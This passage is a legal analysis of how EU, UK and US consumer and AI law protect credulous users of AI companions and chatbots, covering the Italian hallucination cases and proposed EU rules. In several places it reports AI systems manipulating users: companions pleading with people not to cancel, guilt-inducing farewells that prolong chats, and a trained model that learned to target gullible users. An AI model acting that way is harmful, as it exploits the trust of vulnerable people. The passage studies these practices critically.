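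The practice must also be likely to distort the behaviour "only" of that group. A strict reading would defeat most claims. If a practice misled both older people and people with a mental infirmity, the law might protect neither group, because the practice affected both. Duivenvoorde thinks legislators cannot have meant this, and that "only" probably just separates this test from the other two. He notes that most writers don't discuss it as a separate requirement.

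The trader must also have been reasonably able to foresee the effect. The trader need not have intended it, and Ondrejová writes that an accidental effect on vulnerable people is enough. But the law expects only reasonable precautions. Linky's notifications blur the line between humans and AI characters, so it could reasonably foresee that some users would confuse the two. It is harder to say what a provider should foresee from one user's private conversations.

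Finally, the test permits ordinary advertising exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally. A slogan like "the friend who never sleeps" would probably pass. But credulous people are the ones who take such statements literally, so a broad exception would leave them little protection on the ground of credulity. In 2010 the Czech Supreme Administrative Court held that the permissible amount of exaggeration depends on the audience, including its age and how perceptive it is. On that approach, the exception should be narrower where the audience is more trusting. The exception also covers only advertising, and an AI companion telling a user in a private chat that it loves him is not obviously advertising.

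### Why so few cases turn on it

In 2013 Duivenvoorde had difficulty naming a clear case for Article 5(3) that the rule on targeted groups would not already cover. The decisions that Ondrejová collected twelve years later mostly support his view. In 2014 the Czech Supreme Administrative Court accepted that sick people are more willing than healthy people to believe in a cure, but one of its two rulings that year expressly concerned advertisements targeted at the sick. In 2015 the same court recognised that people arranging a funeral for someone close to them are less able to make decisions.

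Some of the best-known examples are older than the UCPD. In *Buet* (1989), the Court of Justice thought that people trying to catch up on their education were especially vulnerable to sellers of learning materials. An Italian decision of 1995 treated people in pain similarly. In the Czech cases about illness, the court reasoned that sick people are more credulous because they are sick. None of these decisions protected a group of healthy adults simply because they were credulous.

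*Compass Banca* suggests that authorities can find easier routes than the vulnerable-consumer rules. The AGCM noted that people who apply for loans often need money quickly, which sounds like an argument about vulnerability. But it used the point to assess how serious the bank's conduct was, and brought the case under the rules on aggressive practices.

### Pressure, misfortune and the companion that won't let go

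A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A practice can be aggressive even if the buyer has no false beliefs, so the rules on aggressive practices are the most promising part of the UCPD for users who depend on an AI companion.

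A debt collector plainly has a position of power over a debtor. The provider of a companion app arguably has one too when its character has become someone's main source of company, since the provider can withdraw that company or make its loss feel painful. No court seems to have ruled on this point. A court might decide that a user who can close the app at any time is under no pressure in the legal sense. *Compass Banca* supports this view to some extent, because the Court did not treat a suggestive sales arrangement as pressure in itself.

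Article 9 lists what a court must consider, including the timing and persistence of the conduct and any burdensome obstacles to ending a contract. An AI companion's pleading when a user tries to cancel fits both descriptions better than a hint at the end of an ordinary chat. Under Article 9(c), the court also considers whether the trader exploited a specific misfortune, or a circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, to influence the consumer's decision about the product. Grief is the obvious example, and users often tell AI companions about it.

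But Article 9(c) applies only if the trader is aware of the misfortune, whereas the vulnerable-group test requires only that the trader could have foreseen the effect. A salesman who hears that a customer's wife has died is aware of it. If a user tells a chatbot the same thing and no employee reads it, it is much less clear whether the company is aware. The company could argue that it did not know, even if the chatbot mentioned the death in its next message.

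### The British version

Britain has kept the vulnerable-group test but removed two obstacles, the words "only" and "clearly identifiable". Section 247 of the UK Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) applies when a group of consumers is particularly vulnerable to a practice in a way that the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee. The listed grounds for vulnerability are age, physical or mental health, credulity and the consumer's circumstances, and the phrase "among other things" leaves the list open.

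A British claimant could therefore avoid the argument about whether loneliness or debt counts. He would still have to describe a group he belongs to, show that the provider could have foreseen the group's weakness, and prove that the average member would have been affected. This makes the hardest condition easier for credulous users of AI assistants to meet, but it still applies.

Other changes in the Act may help them as much. According to Lewis Silkin, British law does not expect the average consumer to know something the trader has concealed, even if they could have learned it elsewhere. When a trader invites people to buy, leaving out material information breaches the law even without proof that the omission affected anyone's decision. A provider selling a premium tier in Britain could not defend omitting a material fact by arguing that customers would have bought the tier anyway.

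### Italy's cases against chatbots

The AGCM has taken the clearest enforcement action against chatbots under these rules. In April 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese provider DeepSeek over "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that chatbots produce. AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, sets out the charges in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision it issued after the AGCM asked for its opinion.

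DeepSeek's chat window had one notice, "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The homepage, sign-up page and log-in page had no warning. DeepSeek admitted in its terms of use that answers might contain errors, but the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find them.

The AGCM treated this as a misleading omission, so it had to identify a transactional decision even though the service is free. It reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is such a decision, and that users without a proper warning make it in the mistaken belief that they can rely fully on the answers. It added that the omission could affect later decisions based on those answers, in areas such as health and finance. The first argument stretches a definition that mostly concerns buying and paying, though it also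 covers keeping a product. The second goes further, since skipping a doctor's appointment because of a false answer isn't obviously a decision about a product. If courts accepted both, the UCPD would cover a large part of what goes wrong with free assistants.

They have not had the chance to decide. AGCM (2025) records that DeepSeek replied that its existing notices were sufficient, that it did not advertise in Italy and that no provider had managed to eliminate hallucinations. It nevertheless offered commitments, including a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box telling users always to verify answers because they may contain inaccuracies. Similar notices would appear at sign-up and inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek would also translate its terms into Italian and work to reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training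 and access to current sources.

The AGCM accepted the commitments on 16 December 2025, closed the case without finding an infringement, and announced this in its weekly bulletin on 5 January, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). The commitments are binding and have no end date. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out and can be fined between €10,000 and €10 million for breaking them. Nobody received compensation.

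Two more cases ended the same way, as AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) announced in April. One concerned the French provider Mistral, and the other concerned Nova AI, a Turkish service that gives users one interface to other companies' chatbots. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that the AGCM found Nova AI had left people unsure whether it combined the chatbots' answers into something new or just passed them on. Nova AI had to explain this and show what each paid plan contained. This is close to Case C because the mistake concerned what paying customers get for their money.

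The AGCM assessed DeepSeek's old notice by what the average consumer would understand from it. It did not use the vulnerable-group test, and did not need to because the notice was so vague. The remedy also suits the average consumer. It protects people who read "always verify" and then do so, but the users who most need the warning may be the ones who ignore it. Krook also points to growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can increase trust in it. The AGCM's decision contains no test of whether users notice or understand the new banners, and PPC Land observes that DeepSeek must report on its measures but does not have to prove that errors have fallen.

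In a side dispute, the communications regulator refused to give the opinion, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. To rebut this, AGCM staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida. DeepSeek thanked them for asking, said it was well and asked how they were. The AGCM described this reply as relating to the user empathetically and relied on it to show that a chatbot is a different kind of product from a search engine. It did not consider whether this friendliness leads people to trust the answers more than they should.

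### How Cases A and C would fare

The user in Case C bought a premium tier because he believed it checked medical facts before answering. His payment is plainly a transactional decision, so his claim depends on what the provider told him. If the sales page promised such checks, the provider made a factual claim about a main characteristic of the product, and an authority could require the provider to produce evidence for it. The user would not need to show that he was especially vulnerable.

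If the page promised only "more reliable answers", the claim would depend on whether the average consumer would infer that something checks the facts. *Compass Banca* helps the buyer, since the Court accepted that ordinary people can't work out the details of a technical offer without clear information. A banner like the Italian one would hurt him, because a reasonably careful buyer would have read it and drawn the opposite conclusion. He could then try the vulnerable-group test, but he would probably fail to show that he belongs to a "clearly identifiable group", because he is neither old nor ill and his only connection with the other members is that they made the same mistake.

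Case A, the older man who pays every month for a companion he believes is a person, may be the weaker claim, although it looks like the stronger one. If the app concealed that the companion was an AI, or gave it a job and a home city and let him infer the rest, the deception concerns the nature of the product and could mislead careful people too. But if the app stated clearly at sign-up and in every chat that he was talking to an AI, the average consumer would not be misled, and the man would have to rely on Article 5(3).

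His age places him in a recognised group, and the provider could probably foresee that some older users would be confused. But the test is how the practice affects the "average member of that group". Most older people would understand a clear and repeated statement that a companion is an AI, so the man would lose because he is more credulous than his group, just as he would lose under the average-consumer test. A diagnosis of dementia would change this, because he would then be compared with other people who have dementia. Evidence that he is merely trusting would help much less.

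The rules on aggressive practices might still protect him if he tried to cancel and the companion begged him to stay. That claim would depend on whether the provider had a position of power over him and used it to apply pressure. His case is weaker until then. If he would go on paying after learning the truth, the false belief did not cause the payments, so a deception claim would lack the material distortion it requires.

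## What would the AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act add?

The man in Case A would probably lose under the UCPD if his companion app had told him clearly that it was an AI. Three newer EU texts might help him more. The AI Act, already in force, prohibits some AI systems that exploit people's weaknesses. The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would reword the UCPD's vulnerable-group test and add rules on the design of online products. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, deals directly with emotional dependence on chatbots, but only for minors. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to negotiate the DFA and the KIDS Act and may change both.

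### The AI Act's ban on exploiting weakness

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. EPR, a European network of disability-service organisations, explains that Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It bans selling or using such a system if its objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

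Article 5(1)(b) does not list credulity among the vulnerabilities it covers, so it does not protect a healthy, solvent adult who believes things too readily, however skilfully a system exploits this. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to single out gullible simulated users. If a product on sale did the same, the ban could protect users whose gullibility came from dementia or old age but not the others, even though the system treated them all alike.

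In other ways the ban reaches further than the UCPD's vulnerable-group test. It protects individuals as well as groups, so nobody has to define a clearly identifiable group and ask how its average member would behave. It also doesn't require a decision about a product. If an AI companion talked an older user out of seeing his family, the UCPD would probably not help him, but the AI Act might. A harmful effect is enough, so an authority doesn't have to prove that the provider intended it.

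Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the social or economic ground covers lasting conditions such as extreme poverty, and may cover temporary ones such as unemployment or heavy debt. The Guidelines give the example of a system that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The borrower in Case B, who is already in debt, would therefore fit this ground well, whereas lawyers disagree about whether debt counts under the UCPD.

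Under the same guidelines, loneliness does not count because anyone can experience it and it isn't a specific social or economic situation. For lonely people, the Commission points instead to Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It covers everyone, including credulous people, because it depends on the technique and not on the victim. But an authority has to identify such a technique, and an AI companion that is merely warm and always available might not use one.

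The guidelines don't bind courts. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that applying Article 5 requires assessing each case individually.

### How much harm is enough

Both bans apply only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. The AI Act's preamble mentions harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests, including harm that builds up over time. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are.

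The threshold is a serious obstacle to claims about subscriptions. A fee of €20 a month adds up to €2,400 over ten years, a lot of money for someone on a small pension, but a provider would answer that the user received ten years of conversation in return. An authority would have a stronger case if the man had borrowed to pay for virtual gifts or cut himself off from his family. The UCPD has no such threshold, so an authority could act over a misleading €20 sale.

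I suspect few authorities would choose the AI Act for a case they could bring under consumer law. The attraction would be the fines, which can reach 7% of global annual turnover for breaches of Article 5 (Evans and Nance, *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*).

EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 without adding credulity to Article 5(1)(b). The new prohibitions cover apps that make nude images of people and systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates these prohibitions to 2 December 2026. The amendments also postponed many duties for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

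### The duty to say that it is an AI

Another part of the AI Act may matter more for a man who thinks his AI companion is human. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since August 2026. The July amendments gave some providers more time to label synthetic content but did not postpone this duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

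The AI Act doesn't require a provider to tell people they are interacting with an AI if that is already obvious to a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which is the UCPD's average consumer again. A provider could argue that no reasonable person would download an app that advertises "AI friends" and think the friends were human. The preamble softens this a little, since providers should take into account the characteristics of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if their systems are also meant for them, but here too credulity is missing.

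Article 50 would help the man most if his app, like Linky, mixed human and AI characters. If the app had told him once, when he signed up, the provider could probably say it had met its duty, even if he had forgotten the message a year later.

### A directive becomes a regulation

The DFA would turn the UCPD into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add a new Chapter III on "digital fairness". The European Commission says the proposal carries over the UCPD's general ban, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its blacklist, and maintains the level of protection. A single text would replace 27 national versions and allow the Commission to enforce the rules itself in some cross-border cases. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Commission enforcement is the more important reason for the change, because the Commission can enforce only provisions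 that apply directly.

Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of a Chapter III duty would be unfair in itself. An authority that found a breach would not also have to show that the trader fell short of professional diligence or that the average consumer would have decided differently. This would help credulous users, because a breach would count however trusting the user was. But some Chapter III rules refer to a likely effect on "consumers", and courts might measure that effect by the average consumer out of habit.

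### Old and new wording of Article 5(3)

The proposal also rewrites the vulnerable-group test. The table compares the grounds of vulnerability, using the wording that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports.

| Ground | UCPD, in force | DFA, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Health | "mental or physical infirmity" | "disability" |
| Age | Listed | Listed |
| Credulity | Listed | Listed |
| Circumstances | Not listed, though lawyers disagree about whether the list is complete | "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" |

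The last row is based partly on the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices, which require the trader to be aware of the misfortune. Under the new Article 5(3), it would be enough that the trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability. A provider could no longer defend itself just by saying that no employee had read the chat in which a user mentioned his wife's death.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the change. They read the new wording as recognising that personal circumstances, and not only membership of a category such as old age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. They present this as clarifying how people already interpret the UCPD.

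In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), sees a higher bar for protection, under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". The concern is that online vulnerability depends on the situation. Financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how a person responds to a sales tactic, and companies can infer the weakness from behaviour and adapt to it.

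Which side is right depends on whether the UCPD's list of grounds is complete. If it is, as Ondrejová thinks, the DFA adds a new ground. If it isn't, a lonely or tired consumer can already argue that he is vulnerable without proving that his condition is grave, and adding a ground that requires gravity could lead a court to infer that milder circumstances no longer count. The British version avoids this problem because it lists the consumer's circumstances without requiring them to be grave.

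Little changes for purely credulous users. The requirement of gravity seems to apply only to "misfortune or circumstance", so credulity would remain a ground on its own. If the final text keeps the UCPD's reference to a clearly identifiable group, a claimant would still need to show which group he belongs to. Badly educated users might be worse off, because Ondrejová places a low level of education under "infirmity", and it is harder to describe as a disability. They would have to argue that it is a grave circumstance or rely on credulity.

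### When staying counts as a decision

Article 3(3) of the DFA would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which would settle whether staying in a chat is one. Sibony and colleagues treat this too as a clarification of existing law. If they are right, it also supports the Italian competition authority's argument that choosing a free chatbot is a transactional decision.

Article 3(3) could matter more to companion users than the new wording on vulnerability. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept users chatting longer but didn't get them to spend money. Under that article, the provider couldn't answer a complaint about such a tactic just by pointing out that nobody bought anything. The authority would still have to show that the tactic distorted users' decision to stay.

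A user who sees his friends less because of an AI companion would still have no claim for the harm to those friendships, but he could complain about the tactics that kept him in the app.

### Interfaces that manipulate

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces the wording to the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose ban applies only to online platforms. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover a companion app that doesn't host other users' content.

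A chatbot's messages are less obviously part of its "interface", but the DSA defines an interface as any software, including apps, which is broad enough to include them. The word "operate" would also help, because a provider still operates the app that sends a guilt-inducing farewell even if the model learned the farewell in training and the provider never wrote it. Article 10 does not require that the provider intended to manipulate anyone.

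Alongside this general rule, the DFA has a blacklist of ten dark patterns that are unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal's examples are fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The last of these resembles the pleading of Nomi's companion. One plea might not count as "repeated", but returning to the subject every evening probably would. The user would not need to show that he was vulnerable, that he believed the companion had feelings, or that the provider held a position of power over him.

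The Commission could extend the blacklist by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without waiting for a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and want it to cover offline practices too. The power may be one of the most useful parts of the proposal for AI products, which change faster than legislators can act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over it, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

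### Advertising and prices

Chapter III is weakest on advertising. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling in only two situations: when a trader is reasonably certain that it is dealing with a minor, and when the profile draws on special categories of personal data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation.

This would stop a provider from choosing a user's advertisements based on what he confides about his heart disease. It would not obviously stop a provider from using the fact that he is lonely, in debt or inclined to believe whatever the assistant tells him. None of these is a special category of data, although a detailed profile of someone's loneliness might reveal something about mental health. The borrower in Case B could see a loan offer because she had told the assistant that she couldn't pay her rent, and Article 12 would not forbid it.

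According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. Of the measures in the package, that ban would have most directly addressed assistants that advertise to people who trust them too much. Without it, an authority would have to rely on the vulnerable-group test or the general rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and prove its case in the ordinary way.

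Vulnerable adults would get more protection on pricing than on advertising. Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling where it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. For example, a provider could not use profiling to raise the price of a companion subscription for a user it knew was recently widowed and desperate for company, if the increase was reasonably likely to harm him. It is hard to explain why such a person should be protected from a personalised price but not from a personalised advertisement. Neither article would require traders to collect extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable.

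Article 14 of the DFA would require traders to show the real-money value of items priced in a virtual currency that users buy. This would apply to companion apps that sell gifts and extra messages for their own currency. It would help users who lose track of what they spend, whatever they believe about the companion.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the phrase "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the DFA and the KIDS Act. Press reports on a leaked draft described the AI interactions as systems that simulate human relationships to prolong interaction, according to a summary on the Chinese financial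 site Eastmoney, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026).

Providers could keep such features, but their main duty would be to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in. People who answer such consultations are not a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence of what most users want.

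An off switch works for people who know they have a problem and want help with it, and many people would gladly turn off autoplay. It is little use to users who don't understand what the AI is, because someone who thinks his companion really misses him has no reason to look for a setting that stops it from saying so. A dependent user may understand the setting perfectly and still not use it.

Letting users switch features off would also be harder with AI companions than with video services, because a video service still shows videos without autoplay, but a companion without simulated affection is a different product. A provider might let users turn off streaks and reminder messages but not the affection, and it could argue that consumers could reasonably expect no more. Authorities would then have to decide which parts of the simulated friendship are optional features and which are essential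 to the product.

Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that providers will use the switch as a defence. Some addictive features might already be unlawful as manipulative interfaces or under the general ban on unfair practices. If offering the switch excused those features, Article 17 would leave users worse off than before. The final text could easily remove this risk by stating that the switch does not excuse a breach of other provisions.

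### AI agents that buy things

The DFA would add rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the Irish law firm William Fry, consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract the agent proposes, only those that meet criteria such as a price above a set amount, or none. They could change their choice at any time. If they chose confirmation, the agent would have to show them key information before they committed to a contract.

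Article 26(4)(b) would apply whatever he chose. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. William Fry compares this to the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes to a client. It also notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one that earns commissions would have to ask each time.

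This rule is directly relevant to users who mistake paid suggestions for neutral advice, but it covers less than it seems to. The DFA defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract. An assistant that only recommends a product and supplies a link would probably fall outside this definition. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not help the borrower in Case B even if the assistant filled in the loan application for her.

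Asking for confirmation also relies on the user being suspicious. A person who trusts the assistant may read "we receive a commission for this" and press "yes" because the assistant has always been kind to him. The agent would not have to check that the purchase made sense for him.

Under the proposed rule on free trials, the provider would have to remind the consumer when a trial ended, and a paid contract would begin only if he expressly agreed to it at that point. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions to the proposal, includes praise for this rule, but Busch, a professor of European business law, criticises it for covering only trials that cost nothing. A companion app could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the first month.

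### Fines, and the complaint about overlap

For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities act together in cross-border cases, member states would have to set the maximum fine at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover data are unavailable. DeepSeek, by comparison, risks a fine of at most €10 million if it breaks its promises to the Italian authority. A large fine could make retention tactics unprofitable, but people who had paid for subscriptions would not receive the money.

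The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable that would make it fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

Technology companies object that much of the proposed Digital Fairness Act duplicates existing law. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement by an industry association, argues that the DSA, the Consumer Rights Directive and EU data-protection law already cover dark patterns, addictive design and personalised advertising, but that authorities have not yet enforced them consistently. It predicts that several authorities would police similar conduct under different laws, and warns that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could prohibit reminders to turn on two-factor authentication.

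The last point is a fair criticism of the drafting, and an exception for security messages would fix it. The general complaint is weaker for AI assistants than for social networks. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies to platforms and excludes practices that fall under the UCPD, so it doesn't cover most companion apps. Busch thinks the DFA addresses exactly what the DSA and the AI Act leave out, including AI shopping agents. The DSA and the KIDS Act would also take precedence where the proposal overlaps with them. Still, Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants stricter rules than CCIA does, agrees that the relationship between Article 10 and existing law needs clarifying.

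CCIA's other main objection is to the definition of vulnerability in the new Article 5(3), which it calls "vague, dynamic, and subjective". It lists addiction and financial distress among the circumstances that companies would have to foresee. It fears that companies would need to monitor users to comply, contrary to the data-protection principle that they should collect no more data than they need. Articles 12 and 13 expressly address this concern for advertising and pricing. The objection is stronger against the general test, which might leave a company unsure how much of a user's private conversation it is supposed to have noticed.

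### Emotional dependency and the KIDS Act

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act is the most direct rule on companions in these texts. It would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes this as a move from regulating what AI says to children to regulating how it relates to them.

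The rule would not require a false belief, a purchase or significant harm, which suits the way dependence develops. Roeingh imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises to always be there. No single message is alarming, but after months the child may rely on the companion instead of on people.

Several other duties would support the rule. By default, a system could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch on a built-in companion automatically or display it prominently to minors.

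Roeingh's doubts are mostly about where to draw the line. A lonely teenager who finds comfort in an AI companion is using it as intended, and a provider would have to predict when comfort will turn into dependence. The same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. A chatbot can feel like a friend just because it is agreeable and empathetic, and models often acquire these qualities in training, which Article 14 doesn't expressly cover. A chatbot that forgets past conversations may weaken a child's attachment, but if it forgot that the child had suicidal thoughts the previous evening, it could miss a danger, which is why the safety exception exists.

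These problems would arise just as much with adults, but the Commission chose to regulate dependency only for minors. Adults would get the safer design only incidentally, if a provider ran one version of its app for everyone and minors could access it. A provider could instead keep minors out and go on offering adults a companion built to make them attached. Providers whose revenue depends on attachment would have a reason to do this.

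### Case A again

If the app hid the fact that the companion was an AI, the provider has probably misled the average consumer and breached Article 50 of the AI Act. The man then has a good position without relying on his age or the Digital Fairness Act.

If the app told him clearly and he still believed otherwise, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act might give him more protection than the UCPD does, because an authority would assess him rather than the average older person. The authority would have to show that his vulnerability came from his age, that the system exploited it and that significant harm was likely. A monthly fee alone would probably not count as significant harm. His credulity would still set him apart from other older people, so the reworded vulnerable-group test would add little unless some grave event, such as his wife's death, had impaired his judgment and the provider could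 have foreseen it.

The DFA might protect him if he tried to leave. His decision to keep talking would count as transactional, and a companion that begged him every night to stay might break the rules on manipulative interfaces, whatever he believed about the companion. If his subscription had begun as a free trial, the provider would have needed his express agreement before charging him, but he would probably have given it because he thought he was paying to talk to a friend.

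If he never tried to leave, and would have stayed even after learning the truth, the DFA would offer him an off switch that he doesn't want to use. The KIDS Act's rule on emotional dependency would fit his situation much better, but he is too old to be covered by it.

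## Can US deception law protect credulous users of AI assistants?

American law has no list of vulnerable groups like the one in the UCPD. Its general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and consumers can't sue under it. The states have their own consumer-protection statutes, many modelled on Section 5. State attorneys general can sue under those statutes, and consumers often can too. Under all these laws, a credulous user's chances depend largely on whose understanding a court uses to decide what is deceptive. For several decades, American courts used the understanding of a credulous person.

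### From the trusting buyer to the reasonable one

In the 1930s, salesmen for an encyclopedia publisher told people that the company had specially selected them to receive a free set of books, and that they would pay only for a loose-leaf service that kept the books up to date. In fact they were paying the ordinary price for both. A federal appeals court did not believe any buyer would be "fatuous enough" to fall for this, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937). Justice Hugo Black wrote that a lie obvious to experienced people can still deceive others, and that nobody has a duty to suspect the honesty of those he does business with. He wrote that the law protects "the trusting as well as the suspicious".

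*Charles of the Ritz* (1944) concerned a face cream called "Rejuvenescence". The FTC thought the name promised to restore youth, and the company replied that no straight-thinking person could believe that. The appeals court upheld the FTC's order because the law also protected "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". It added that the FTC didn't have to survey the public to find out how buyers understood the name. That year, in *Gelb v. FTC*, the court let the FTC stop a hair-dye maker from calling its colour permanent, although it doubted that anyone expected the dye to colour hair that hadn't grown yet.

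A companion app that gave its character a job and a home city would have risked liability under these decisions, however few users believed in the character. But the decisions also exposed sellers to liability for almost any misreading, which is Duivenvoorde's worry about "idiot proof" marketing. The FTC retreated from this approach in *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), a case about a swimming aid that its seller advertised as invisible under a swimsuit. It refused to hold sellers liable for every outlandish belief among the "foolish or feeble-minded", and gave the example of people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

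The FTC set out its current approach to deception in a 1983 letter to Congress, the Deception Statement. According to ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, the test is whether a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product. Two of the five commissioners opposed the letter. One of them, Patricia Bailey, feared that the word "reasonably" would take protection away from the people who needed it most. Courts now apply the 1983 test.

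The reasonable consumer is still easier to mislead than the EU's average consumer, for two reasons. First, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, so the FTC can win even if most people understood the advertisement correctly. In *Firestone* (1973), ten years before the letter, an appeals court upheld an order against a tyre advertisement that had misled about 15% of people in a survey. EU courts don't define the average consumer statistically. Second, materiality is broader than the UCPD's transactional decision, since it covers a consumer's conduct as well as purchases, and so could include choosing to rely on a free chatbot. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes that the FTC doesn't have to show that the practice deceived any particular person. The same is true in Europe.

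### When the audience is a particular group

The FTC has one way to lower the reasonable-consumer benchmark. Under the Deception Statement, if a practice affects a particular group, or a seller directs it mainly at that group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of the group would respond. Its examples include children, and terminally ill people who hear exaggerated claims about a cure.

This resembles the UCPD's rule on targeted groups, but the word "affects" makes it broader. Read literally, it could cover a group that a provider never targeted, without the European requirements that the group be clearly identifiable and that the trader could have foreseen the effect. In practice, the FTC has mostly applied the rule where the product or advertisement made the audience plain, so a lawyer who relied on "affects" alone would have little case law to cite.

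A more basic problem for credulous users is that the test still uses a *reasonable* member of the group as its standard. That works for people with cancer, because a person can have cancer and reason well, and desperation can lead even a sensible patient to believe in a cure. It works badly for people grouped only by their tendency to believe things too easily, because a reasonable member of that group is nearly a contradiction in terms.

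People with low AI literacy are a better candidate for protection. Because what they lack is knowledge, one can ask what a reasonable person without it would conclude from a friendly, fluent chatbot. Like the UCPD's rule, the American one should cover a provider that aimed its marketing at them. If the provider sold the same product to everybody, an enforcer would probably have to use the general test and show that the provider misled a significant minority of all reasonable users.

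### Unfairness without a false belief

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and a practice can be unfair even if nobody is mistaken about anything. Under the test Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Unfairness is the natural route for a user who knows his companion is an AI but can't bring himself to leave it. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness mentions undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" and gives the example of selling fake cures to cancer patients. Under the statement, a small harm to many people can also count as substantial.

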